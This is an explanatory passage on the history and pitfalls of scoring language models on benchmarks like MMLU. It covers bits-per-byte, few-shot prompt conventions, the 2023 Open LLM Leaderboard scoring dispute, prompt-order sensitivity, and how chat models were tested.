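We can return to the question of which planet is closest to the Sun, without options in the prompt. The answer, "Mercury", has seven bytes, one per letter. Suppose the probability of "Mercury" rises during training while the probability of "Venus", the strongest wrong option, stays at 0.15.

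| Stage of training | Probability of "Mercury" | Cloze scoring | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | Wrong | 5.64 ÷ 7 = 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.08 | Wrong | 3.64 ÷ 7 = 0.52 |
| Late | 0.19 | Correct | 2.40 ÷ 7 = 0.34 |

Between the early and middle stages, "Mercury" becomes four times as probable and bits-per-byte falls from 0.81 to 0.52, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer is still wrong. Dividing by bytes, as in EleutherAI's length correction, also allows comparisons between models with different tokenisers.

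*Signal and Noise* found bits-per-byte more useful for development than the usual metrics, especially on tests that are too hard for small models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses bits-per-byte on 19 benchmarks because models of the size it studies often score near chance on multiple choice.

Bits-per-byte helped to decide what Olmo 3 would be trained on. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They measured each model's bits-per-byte on a range of tests and used the results to predict the best mixture for the full-sized model. Accuracy would have been of little use, because even a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, was too weak to show improvement on their main set of tests. Bits-per-byte already showed differences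 between models with 190 million parameters.

Most of these measurements still use five solved examples in the prompt, but the text to be predicted can be long. For the MATH problems, Ettinger and colleagues used complete solutions written by people. This let them measure how well a small model predicts worked reasoning long before it could produce a correct solution itself.

Bits-per-byte can't replace accuracy, because it ignores the wrong options. If "Mercury" (the correct answer) and "Venus" (a wrong one) both become more probable, bits-per-byte improves even if the model still gives "Venus" the higher probability. It can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, the untrained models' bits-per-byte on MMLU ranges from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on vocabulary size, while their accuracy is always 22.95%. Among trained models with different tokenisers,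 the paper finds only a weak link between bits-per-byte and benchmark scores.

Differences in training can also make bits-per-byte misleading. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens or bytes at once often write better code than ordinary models but have worse bits-per-byte, probably because predicting the next token is no longer their only training goal. Bits-per-byte is therefore most reliable for comparing models that share a tokeniser and a training method, as the small Olmo models did. Ettinger and colleagues checked that bits-per-byte rankings agreed with rankings on the main tests before relying on the metric.

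## How did the format spread, and did it make scores comparable?

Many groups ran the same tests with the same number of examples, both because the format suited base models and because they wanted to compare scores. A score of 60% on MMLU means little until a reader can compare it with an older model's 44%, and the comparison is fair only if both groups ran the test the same way.

The safest way to compare a new model with an older one is to rerun the older one, but outsiders often couldn't. Google never released its 2022 large language model PaLM, and DeepMind also kept Chinchilla private. As Biderman and colleagues point out, when Meta tested LLaMA in 2023, it had to copy both models' scores from their reports. Those scores came from a particular procedure, so a fair comparison required following the same one.

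This favoured whichever procedure came first. If a group had devised a better way to run MMLU in late 2022, it could have tested its own model and any open ones, but it would have had no scores from the new method for PaLM or Chinchilla.

Developers also had a reason to depart from the shared procedure in small ways, because good scores attract customers and investors. Biderman and colleagues describe pressure to choose prompts and tasks that make a model look good. The label "5-shot" specifies only the number of examples, so developers can make such choices and still use it.

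### Which groups copied which setup

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, shows how much a new model's reputation depended on earlier scores. Of the 152 tasks it covers, 124 already had published language model scores, and Gopher beat the best earlier score on 100 of those.

DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, answering with a letter after five examples. DeepMind put this figure in the same table as GPT-3's 43.9%, which it took from Hendrycks and colleagues. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, DeepMind tested Gopher with 0, 1, 5 and 64 examples, the last matching the number in the GPT-3 paper. With 64 examples, Gopher scored 57.2% on TriviaQA, against 71.2% for GPT-3.

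The report also gives its own reason for using probabilities on most tasks, which is that scoring the probability of a text is the most direct thing a language model can do. The quality of a written answer also depends on the method for picking tokens, so testing written answers measures the model and that method together.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) kept the five MMLU examples for Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% despite being much smaller than Gopher. This beat the average forecast of 63.4% that competitive forecasters had made in 2021 for the best MMLU score in June 2023. Such a forecast makes sense only if the test stays the same in the meantime.

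Both DeepMind reports clearly invite comparison with earlier models, but it is an inference that DeepMind chose its numbers of examples for this purpose. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), which has a model recite a relevant passage before it answers, states that it used 5 and 64 examples on Natural Questions "to make a direct comparison with recent LLMs", including PaLM. The evidence for LLaMA is also direct, since Hugging Face consulted members of Meta's team and reports that they had adapted Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU code.

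Biderman and colleagues also had to infer how some ARC-Challenge scores were produced, because several developers had published 25-shot results without describing the prompt. Of the prompts they tried, only the MMLU style, with lettered options, gave results consistent with the published figures for Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. They concluded that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models had used letter scoring on ARC. In a test without examples, Mixtral scored 81.3% with letters and 56.7% with cloze scoring.

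| Model or paper | What it shares with earlier work | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Five examples on MMLU, 64 on TriviaQA | Inferred from the scores printed alongside |
| Chinchilla | Five examples on MMLU | Inferred from the direct comparison with Gopher |
| *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* | 5 and 64 examples on Natural Questions | Stated in the paper |
| LLaMA | MMLU's prompt and letter scoring | Traced to the original code |
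| Mistral, Mixtral and Llama models | Letter scoring on ARC | Inferred from matching scores |

According to Biderman and colleagues, many other papers cite the GPT-3 paper as the source of their method. That paper describes its procedures fairly thoroughly, but OpenAI didn't release the code. Later groups also added refinements that its appendix doesn't cover, so a newcomer who reads the paper won't learn everything about current practice.

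Even a careful report could compare scores produced by different methods. *Scaling Language Models* gives 71.6% for Gopher and 46.8% for GPT-3 on the high-school part of RACE, a reading test. Gopher's prompt included the answer options, and the model answered with a letter, whereas Brown and colleagues left the options out of GPT-3's prompt and scored each one by the ratio described earlier. According to a footnote in the Gopher report, the GPT-3 method raised the accuracy of DeepMind's smaller models but lowered Gopher's. Some of the 25-point gap therefore comes from the scoring method, though the footnote doesn't say how much.

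### Shared software and a public leaderboard

Such differences would disappear if everyone ran the same program. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* offered a shared program for more than 200 tasks. EleutherAI gives each task a version number and asks users to report it, so that the maintainers can fix a bug without making older scores impossible to interpret.

The maintainers had to choose a prompt and scoring method for each task. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, say they first look for a procedure that model developers agree on. If there isn't one, they use the benchmark's official code if it is clear, and otherwise whatever evaluators agree on. They put model developers first partly because outsiders can't retest closed models. Developers are also hard to persuade, often learn earliest how to get good results from a new kind of model, and have enough influence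 that many users will follow them anyway. Everyone who kept the harness's default settings then adopted the developers' practices.

HELM, Stanford's 2022 test suite, also brought many benchmarks into one program, but it prescribed the list of benchmarks as well as the procedure. It gave models five examples on MMLU, as the harness and the original code did.

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the harness to build the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that one of the company's teams had found it almost impossible to reproduce published scores. Many scores came without code, and in most cases the developers had chosen the prompt or setup that suited their model best. The leaderboard therefore ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with one fixed version of the harness.

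The tests on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard included ARC with 25 examples, HellaSwag with 10 and MMLU with five. Only the MMLU number has an obvious precedent. The GPT-3 paper had used 50 examples for ARC-Challenge and 20 for HellaSwag.

More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in ten months, and it scored over 7,500 models in about a year. A small decision in the harness could now change the public rankings of open models.

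### The MMLU dispute of June 2023

In June 2023, users noticed that the leaderboard's MMLU score for LLaMA-65B, the largest LLaMA model, was about 15 points below the one in Meta's paper. In a forum thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user suggested that the prompt explained the gap, since the LLaMA paper mentioned custom prompts but didn't print them. Another user had come close to Meta's score with HELM and thought the leaderboard was wrong.

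The person who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper then posted the prompt, in which the correct continuation was a letter. A commenter on the harness's side replied that their software had looked for the option's text, which was closer to typical practice in language processing. In the thread's example, a mathematics question whose option B is 4, the correct continuation was "B" in Meta's test and "4" in the harness.

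Meta had followed the MMLU paper, while the other side had scored the text of each option, which was the usual method in the GPT-3 paper.

Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs. All three put five solved examples in the prompt, but they differed in other ways:

| Program | Text around the question | How it read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | A first line naming the subject | The most probable of the four letters |
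| HELM | The same line, plus "Question:" | The text the model generated, which had to be the correct letter |
| Harness, January 2023 version | No subject line, but "Question:" and "Choices:" | The most probable full option, such as "B. 4" |

These are the scores in per cent, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
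| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

The original MMLU code and HELM gave similar scores for the stronger models. HELM's stricter rule probably lowers a capable model's score only slightly when the prompt includes five examples.

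The harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points and raised the scores of the three weakest models by 7 to 10 points. Those three scored close to chance when answering with letters, probably because they couldn't reliably match letters to options. With the harness, they gained some points from the wording of the options.

An invented example shows how the harness could take points from a stronger model. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives a probability of 0.40 to A, the correct letter, and 0.30 to D. Letter scoring picks A. Suppose also that option A is 30 tokens long and option D only 5, and that the model copies each of these tokens from the prompt with a probability of 0.97. The full scores are then:

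option A: 0.40 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.16

option D: 0.30 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.26

The harness's method selects D, although the model ranks A higher and copies both texts equally well. Dividing each option's score by its length would lead the method to select A here, but would favour long options in other questions.

The table shows two models changing places depending on which program tested them. Falcon-40B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, was 8 points behind LLaMA-65B under the original code and 4 points ahead under the harness. This contradicts the view of some participants in the thread that the absolute numbers didn't matter because every model on the leaderboard had the same prompt and the better one would still come out ahead. The broad order did survive, with the same four models at the top in all three programs.

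The harness's maintainers changed their code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. The change restored agreement with the published scores but didn't settle which method was best. Hugging Face considered choosing the one with the highest average score, to show as much of each model's ability as possible. It suggested that this would be the original code, though HELM's average over the eight models is slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only four letters might help weak models too much.

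Some smaller differences would remain even with identical code. According to LLaMA's implementer, a prompt that is too long for a model's context window loses its beginning, so two models with different windows may not see the same examples. Results can also vary slightly between runs on the same hardware. Scores also depend on the averaging method. MMLU's official script counts every question equally, but some groups average the 57 subject scores instead, which Biderman and colleagues say can change the result by several points. If a model scores 40% on a subject with 1,000 questions and 80% on one with 100, counting questions equally gives 43.6%, while averaging the subject scores gives 60%.

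### The choice and order of examples

The three programs used the same five MMLU examples, but Hugging Face notes that the order of the examples could vary. It didn't test whether the order mattered, though earlier studies had found that it could matter a great deal.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten random sets of four solved examples and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the examples could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems.

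They traced much of this to the model's tendency to repeat the answers in the prompt, especially the most recent ones. After three positive examples followed by one negative example, the model labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. It was also biased toward words common on the web. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

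Their remedy was to measure the bias and divide it out. They kept the solved examples but replaced the test review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. With one prompt, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Suppose a real review then gets 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative:

positive: 0.58 ÷ 0.618 ≈ 0.94

negative: 0.42 ÷ 0.382 ≈ 1.10

The answer changes to negative. This correction resembles the ratio in the GPT-3 paper, except that its neutral prompt includes the solved examples and so captures the bias they cause. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made accuracy more stable.

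Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples after this correction. They also showed that no single order suited every model. One order gave the largest GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy on the film reviews but the next largest 51.6%. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

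On some tasks, larger models' results varied less between prompts. On film reviews, the standard deviation between prompts was 10.7 points for the smaller GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest. But on a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that example orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

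These results come mainly from classification tasks, where the examples show every label and a model can easily start repeating one. MMLU seems less sensitive to its examples. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual examples with ones from other subjects, or with trivial questions such as which word comes first in a sentence, and the rankings of 11 models barely changed. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples mostly convey the form of an answer.

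Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what happens when all five examples in an MMLU prompt have the same correct letter. They report drops of 12 to 28 points for four models, but the comparison looks faulty because the lower scores come from three difficult subjects, while the baselines appear to cover the whole test. On those three subjects, the same models scored about 29% to 41% without any examples and 22% to 43% with the same-letter examples, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

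### Choosing a prompt with extra answers

If accuracy depends so much on the prompt, a tester with enough labelled questions can try many prompts and report the best score. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* argues that such a score should not be called few-shot, and gives the GPT-3 paper's choice of K, the number of examples in the prompt, as an example. It argues that the score should be compared with those of systems trained on all the labelled data involved, including the questions used to pick the prompt.

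The paper also tested whether five examples are enough to choose a good prompt. It used short factual statements with a missing word, such as a person's birthplace, and about 12 wordings for each kind of fact. One selection method hid each of the five examples in turn and checked how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. The wording this method chose was usually only a little better than a random one. For the largest GPT-3 model, the method chose the truly best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

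Models whose prompts were chosen using extra data often outperformed larger models whose prompts were chosen using only the five examples. Two "5-shot" scores may therefore rank models wrongly if only one developer tuned its prompt.

### Small changes that move models up and down

Alzahrani and colleagues changed details of MMLU and recorded how 11 models ranked. They found that a small change can move a model by up to eight places.

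The most extreme change was to put the correct answer in the same position in every question. With every correct answer at B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 46.4% to 69.4% and from tenth place to second. With every correct answer at A, the base model Llama 2 7B rose from last place to first. Both models evidently preferred certain letters, which raised their scores on the altered tests. In the normal test the correct answers are spread over the four letters, so a preference can't help in this way. The eight-place move is best read as evidence of this bias, and it exaggerates how unstable an ordinary leaderboard is.

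More realistic changes still affected the rankings. Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, dropped from third place to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues used cloze scoring or replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, never moved by more than two places. The researchers suspect that Yi-6B had become too closely fitted to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check its training data.

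They also shuffled the options within each question, on three subjects where they had checked that no option referred to another. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, while Yi-34B and Llama 2 70B stayed first and second. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and chance could easily have reordered some of the closely ranked models.

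Other changes, such as removing the subject name or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:", hardly mattered. The rankings shifted mainly when the options or the way the program read the answer changed, and mostly among small and medium-sized models. Large gaps between models are therefore fairly safe to interpret, but a difference of 2 or 3 points may depend on the setup.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, which shows the model the answer options but compares the probabilities of their texts rather than their letters. They found that it was less biased towards particular answer positions than letter scoring, though usually less accurate. They say it was used for PaLM, among others, so the leading models of 2021 and 2022 may not have shared a scoring method.

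### What fixed examples and open code can settle

MMLU's fixed examples partly address the objection that developers can tune their prompts, and open code also fixes the wording and the scoring. Once the harness matched the original program, anyone with access to a model's weights could check its leaderboard score, and a developer could no longer gain a few points from an undisclosed prompt.

A shared harness makes scores comparable only if everyone runs the same version. Hugging Face kept its leaderboard on one version while the harness continued to change, and later found that people using newer versions got different scores.

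Developers can also adapt the model to the prompt, which can raise its score without teaching it anything about the subjects tested. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to suit the leaderboard's format, including the characters that separated parts of the prompt in particular versions of the harness.

Even an identical procedure can suit one model better than another. When the leaderboard tested models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it treated a colon as the end of every model's answer. This cut off models that tended to write a colon before they reached the result. Several models, mostly from 01.AI, scored 0 but later did quite well on harder mathematical problems.

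One solution is to run each test with several prompts and report the range of scores. BigScience, an international research project, built tools for this, and most of its papers reported results that way. However, each added prompt requires another run of the test, and older models have only one published score to compare with the range.

On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, EleutherAI's base model GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4% with cloze scoring and 26.5% with lettered options. EleutherAI had trained the model on its own text collection, the Pile. Biderman and colleagues write that if the GPT-3 paper had made lettered options the standard, they could plausibly have decided that the Pile was worthless and wasted a lot of time looking for the fault.

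## Why were instruction-tuned models still tested this way?

Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. An instruction-tuned model shouldn't need them for that, because a tester can ask it to reply with one letter. But testers mostly kept the five-shot prompts that Hendrycks and colleagues had designed for GPT-3, even after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and chat assistants became the most widely used language models.

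Few-shot direct-answer prompts also suit instruction-tuned models less well than base models. Developers train chat assistants further on conversations, where a good reply is usually a sentence or more, but a strict scoring program gives no credit for a correct sentence without an option letter. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore lower its score.

### The numbers of examples in the GPT-4 report

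The table of academic benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, gives the number of solved examples beside each score. OpenAI used five for MMLU, 25 for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag. The MMLU number came from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other two match those Hugging Face used for its leaderboard later that year. The examples included written reasoning only for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

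OpenAI ran these tests on the base version of GPT-4, for which solved examples made sense. The public could use only the instruction-tuned version, but other companies quoted the base model's 86.4% on MMLU as GPT-4's score. Anyone who wanted to compare a chat assistant with that score had a reason to use five examples too.

### Reasons for keeping the old prompts

Comparing scores with earlier ones mattered as much for chat assistants as it had for base models. A company that switched to plain requests without examples would have had a more natural test, but no earlier scores to compare the results with.

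Existing test software also worked on instruction-tuned models, which still accept plain text and compute a probability for every token. A tester could load one into EleutherAI's harness and get an MMLU score without changing the code. In 2023, Hugging Face's leaderboard ranked chat models and base models with the same prompts.

Some researchers had a better reason, which was to measure what a model knows separately from how well it follows instructions about format. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested whether telling a model that it is an expert improves its work, using instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason. For MMLU, they used five examples and letter scoring so that the result would reflect "the model's internal knowledge distribution rather than its instruction-following format compliance".

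This works for the reply's format, because a model that can answer correctly loses no points if it would have begun its reply with "Sure".

Hu and colleagues' results also show that letter scoring doesn't completely isolate knowledge. Putting a description of a suitable expert before the five examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71.7% to 69.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 68.4% to 46.3%. On the social science subjects, where the prompt simply described a capable and helpful assistant, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

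The description didn't change the models' weights, so it can't have erased any knowledge. A score below chance suggests that the description skewed the probabilities of the answer letters. Even replacing Llama's default system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) with an empty one lowered its score by 4.4 points. A chat model's letter score therefore measures its knowledge under one particular set of instructions.

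### HELM's rerun of MMLU in 2024

By 2024, companies were reporting MMLU scores for chat assistants without giving enough detail for others to reproduce them. In May of that year, Mai and Liang published *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, for which they reran the whole test on 25 models and compared their results with the developers' own.

They had several complaints about the published scores. Some developers had used unusual prompting methods, as Google did when it compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Many hadn't published their prompts or used open evaluation software, and the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 reports relied on private versions of the models. Outsiders also got different results from tests described in the same way. Google reported a five-shot score of 71.8% for Gemini Pro, while Akter and colleagues had measured 65.22% in 2023.

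For the rerun, Mai and Liang used every test question in all 57 subjects and gave every model the same five examples for each subject. They also wanted to use identical prompts, but two generations of Anthropic's Claude made this impossible.

Claude 2 accepted only prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Anthropic's interface returned an error for the standard MMLU text, so Mai and Liang reformatted the prompt. Claude 3 accepted the text but replied in complete sentences, even though each of the five examples ended in a single letter. Mai and Liang therefore added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

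The examples were in the prompt to show the form of the answer, but for Claude 3 one short sentence did this instead.

Mai and Liang also gave up letter scoring. Anthropic's interface for Claude 3, like those of many other recent models, didn't provide token probabilities, so the model had to write the letter. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
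|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.2 | 73.8 | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
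| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 71.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 open models scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average, and Mistral 7B was the only one of them whose score differed by more than 2 points.

Chat models' trouble with the format may not explain the whole difference. The open models in the table appear to be mostly base models, for which the five-shot prompt works as intended, while the closed ones are chat assistants. Anyone can also download an open model and test exactly the version that its developer tested. For GPT-4, however, the developer tested the base model, while HELM tested an instruction-tuned version released three months after the report, so some of the 4 points may reflect the change of model.

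The Claude 2.1 result is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have used a different prompt for its 78.5%, perhaps one that suited the model better, and HELM's rearranged prompt may have lowered the score. Mistral 7B dropped 3.5 points, so a gap of this size can occur with an open model too. The rerun is good evidence that the published scores for closed models weren't comparable, but it can't show how much each cause contributed.

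### The most probable letter and the written reply

Where a tester can see the probabilities, letter scoring avoids the problem of full-sentence replies, but it may credit a chat model with an answer it wouldn't have given. *My Answer is C* found that Llama 2 7B Chat's most probable letter disagreed with its written reply on about half of the MMLU questions, although the two methods' accuracies were only 6 points apart. Two methods can therefore produce similar scores while marking different questions correct.

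The mismatch between the most probable letter and the written answer matters because people who use a chat assistant see only the written reply. The most probable letter after "Answer:" is a reasonable definition of a base model's answer, since the model has no other intended way of answering. If a chat assistant gives a wrong letter followed by a correct explanation, or the reverse, it is unclear which to grade. The same study found that the mismatch persisted even when the prompt told the model to start its reply with an option letter.

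An instruction-tuned model can begin its reply with "Sure" or "The" instead of the answer. One way to prevent this is to write the first few words of the reply for it. *System X* (Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir, 2026) uses this method to have a small chat model choose among possible actions for a customer service system. The user's message describes the situation, lists the options with numbers in square brackets and asks for one number. The program then starts the assistant's reply with "Best answer: [" and compares the possible numbers as continuations.

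The closing bracket counts as part of each answer. Without it, a program that looked only at the next token might not be able to tell option 1 from option 12, since both can begin with the token "1". With it, the program compares "1]" with "12]" and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each, as in cloze scoring. It then divides each result by the total for all the options:

P(option k) = p(k) ÷ [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(K)]

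In the invented planet question, the four letters had a total probability of 0.60. Dividing by that total raises B from 0.30 to 0.50 but doesn't change the ranking of the letters. It also hides the 0.40 that went to other tokens. Starting the reply with suitable words is more useful, because it should move most of that 0.40 to the letters before the program divides.

This still doesn't guarantee that the model would have chosen the same option in a free reply. Bukhari and colleagues compare the model's choices with the correct answers, not with what it would have written freely. This hardly matters for their purpose, since the software acts on the option with the highest score. A benchmark meant to describe a chat assistant also needs to compare the choices with the model's free replies.

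### Fitting solved examples into a chat

A chat template puts markers around each message to show where it starts and ends and whether it comes from the user or the assistant. These markers appear throughout an instruction-tuned model's later training. The standard five-shot prompt has none, so a tester has to decide how to combine the prompt with the template.

The simplest choice is to omit the chat template and send the prompt as plain text. This keeps the test identical to the one for base models, but the format was rare in the model's later training, and few people will use the model that way.

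Another choice is to put the whole prompt, with its five examples, into a single user message. The markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's turn then separate the final "Answer:" from the model's answer. In training, the start of a helpful reply usually follows those markers, so the pattern that makes a letter likely in plain text is weaker.

A tester can also present each example as a chat exchange, with the question as the user's message and the answer letter as the assistant's reply. In a 5-shot test, the conversation then contains five replies in the required form before the test question. EleutherAI's harness has one setting that applies a chat template and another that splits the examples into separate turns, so "5-shot" can mean that the examples appear as plain text, inside a single chat message, or as separate turns.

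Inspect, the library from the UK AI Security Institute, splits its MMLU examples into conversation turns. A system message names the subject, and each user message repeats an instruction to reply only with "ANSWER:" and a letter. A base model wouldn't need the repetition because it can infer the format from the examples, but it makes each turn look like a normal request. In the published sample, the instruction asks for "ANSWER:" but the assistant's example replies use "Answer:", so a model can't match both exactly.

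### What extra examples do for chat models

If a chat model already understands the request, adding examples should make little difference. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, tested this with 20 instruction-tuned models. Their benchmark has 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects, many of them about Hong Kong's law, politics and popular culture. They gave each model between zero and five solved examples and used a program to find the chosen letter in its reply. The table shows some of the average scores, in per cent:

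| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 69.1 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 52.5 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 48.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
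| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 42.1 |

At least 14 of the 20 models scored within one point of their zero-shot result when given five examples, whereas GPT-3's MMLU score rose by about 6 points.

The exceptions don't follow a simple pattern. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat gained 3.4 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost almost 5 points with one example and recovered them with two. GPT-3 had similarly done worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none.

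The most striking result is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop from 66.7% with no examples to 47.4% with five. In the five-example test, it often apologized for not understanding the query and asked for more details. Such replies contain no answer letter, so they count as wrong. If its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed at 66.7%, about 29% of its replies were of this kind. The problem began with four examples, when its score in science and technology fell from 74.2% to 57.7%, although its score in the humanities rose by 5 points.

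Cao and colleagues conclude that more examples can confuse a model. Whatever the cause, the 19-point drop can't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew less about Hong Kong after reading five solved questions about it. A tester who followed the usual five-shot rule and published only those scores would have ranked the model near much smaller ones.

Examples can still help when the scoring program compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so that the form of the reply doesn't matter. *OpenLLM-Ro* (2024), a report on Romanian language models, gives RoMistral-7b-Instruct's MMLU score as 49.95% without examples, 50.32% with one, 53.10% with three and 53.19% with five. The program picked the most probable answer each time, so none of the gain came from better-formatted replies. The examples may have made it easier for the model to match letters to options, a known difficulty for small models.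 But RoLlama2-7b-Chat's score on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word refers to, fell from 65.59% without examples to 64.17% with five.

Examples mattered far more on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its solution. In *OpenLLM-Ro*, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.45% with the fewest examples tested and 17.74% with the most. Much of that increase probably came from learning to format answers in Romanian so that the scoring program could extract them, since a few solved problems are unlikely to teach a model much arithmetic.

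### Zero-shot reasoning prompts and separate defaults

In 2024, the large laboratories began testing their chat models with a plain request that allowed reasoning. OpenAI published a small library called simple-evals that year, and described few-shot prompts in its notes as a carry-over from testing base models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, has collected the prompts that four evaluation libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The simple-evals prompt contains no solved examples. It specifies that the letter goes on the last line of the response and includes the instruction "Think step by step before answering." Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 listed both a five-shot MMLU score, which could be compared with older results, and a zero-shot score with reasoning. In its later code for the gpt-oss models, which reason without being told to, OpenAI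 just asks for the final letter. Wording now seems to matter less for such models. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on one of them, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be chance with so few questions.

Evaluation libraries have responded by offering different versions of a test for different models. Inspect runs MMLU without examples by default and recommends this version for instruction-tuned models. It recommends the five-shot version for base models because, it says, the older prompt is closer to filling in a blank, and warns that some chat models will try to talk through the problem instead. By default, both versions turn reasoning off and limit the model to 16 tokens, from which Inspect reads the answer.

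The library's own results on 200 questions show how badly this can go:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro got no credit on the more than 100 questions it reached before the test timed out, because it began to discuss each problem and the program marked the reply wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores can't reflect its knowledge either, since the older Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% in HELM's rerun. The most likely cause is the 16-token limit on replies, which leaves room for "ANSWER: C" but not for an explanation that ends in a letter.

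The five examples raised Claude's score by 18.5 points, far more than chance would explain with 200 questions. At least one modern chat model was evidently still relying on examples to show what form its answer should take. Zero-shot prompting, the recommended default for this kind of model, gave the more misleading score.

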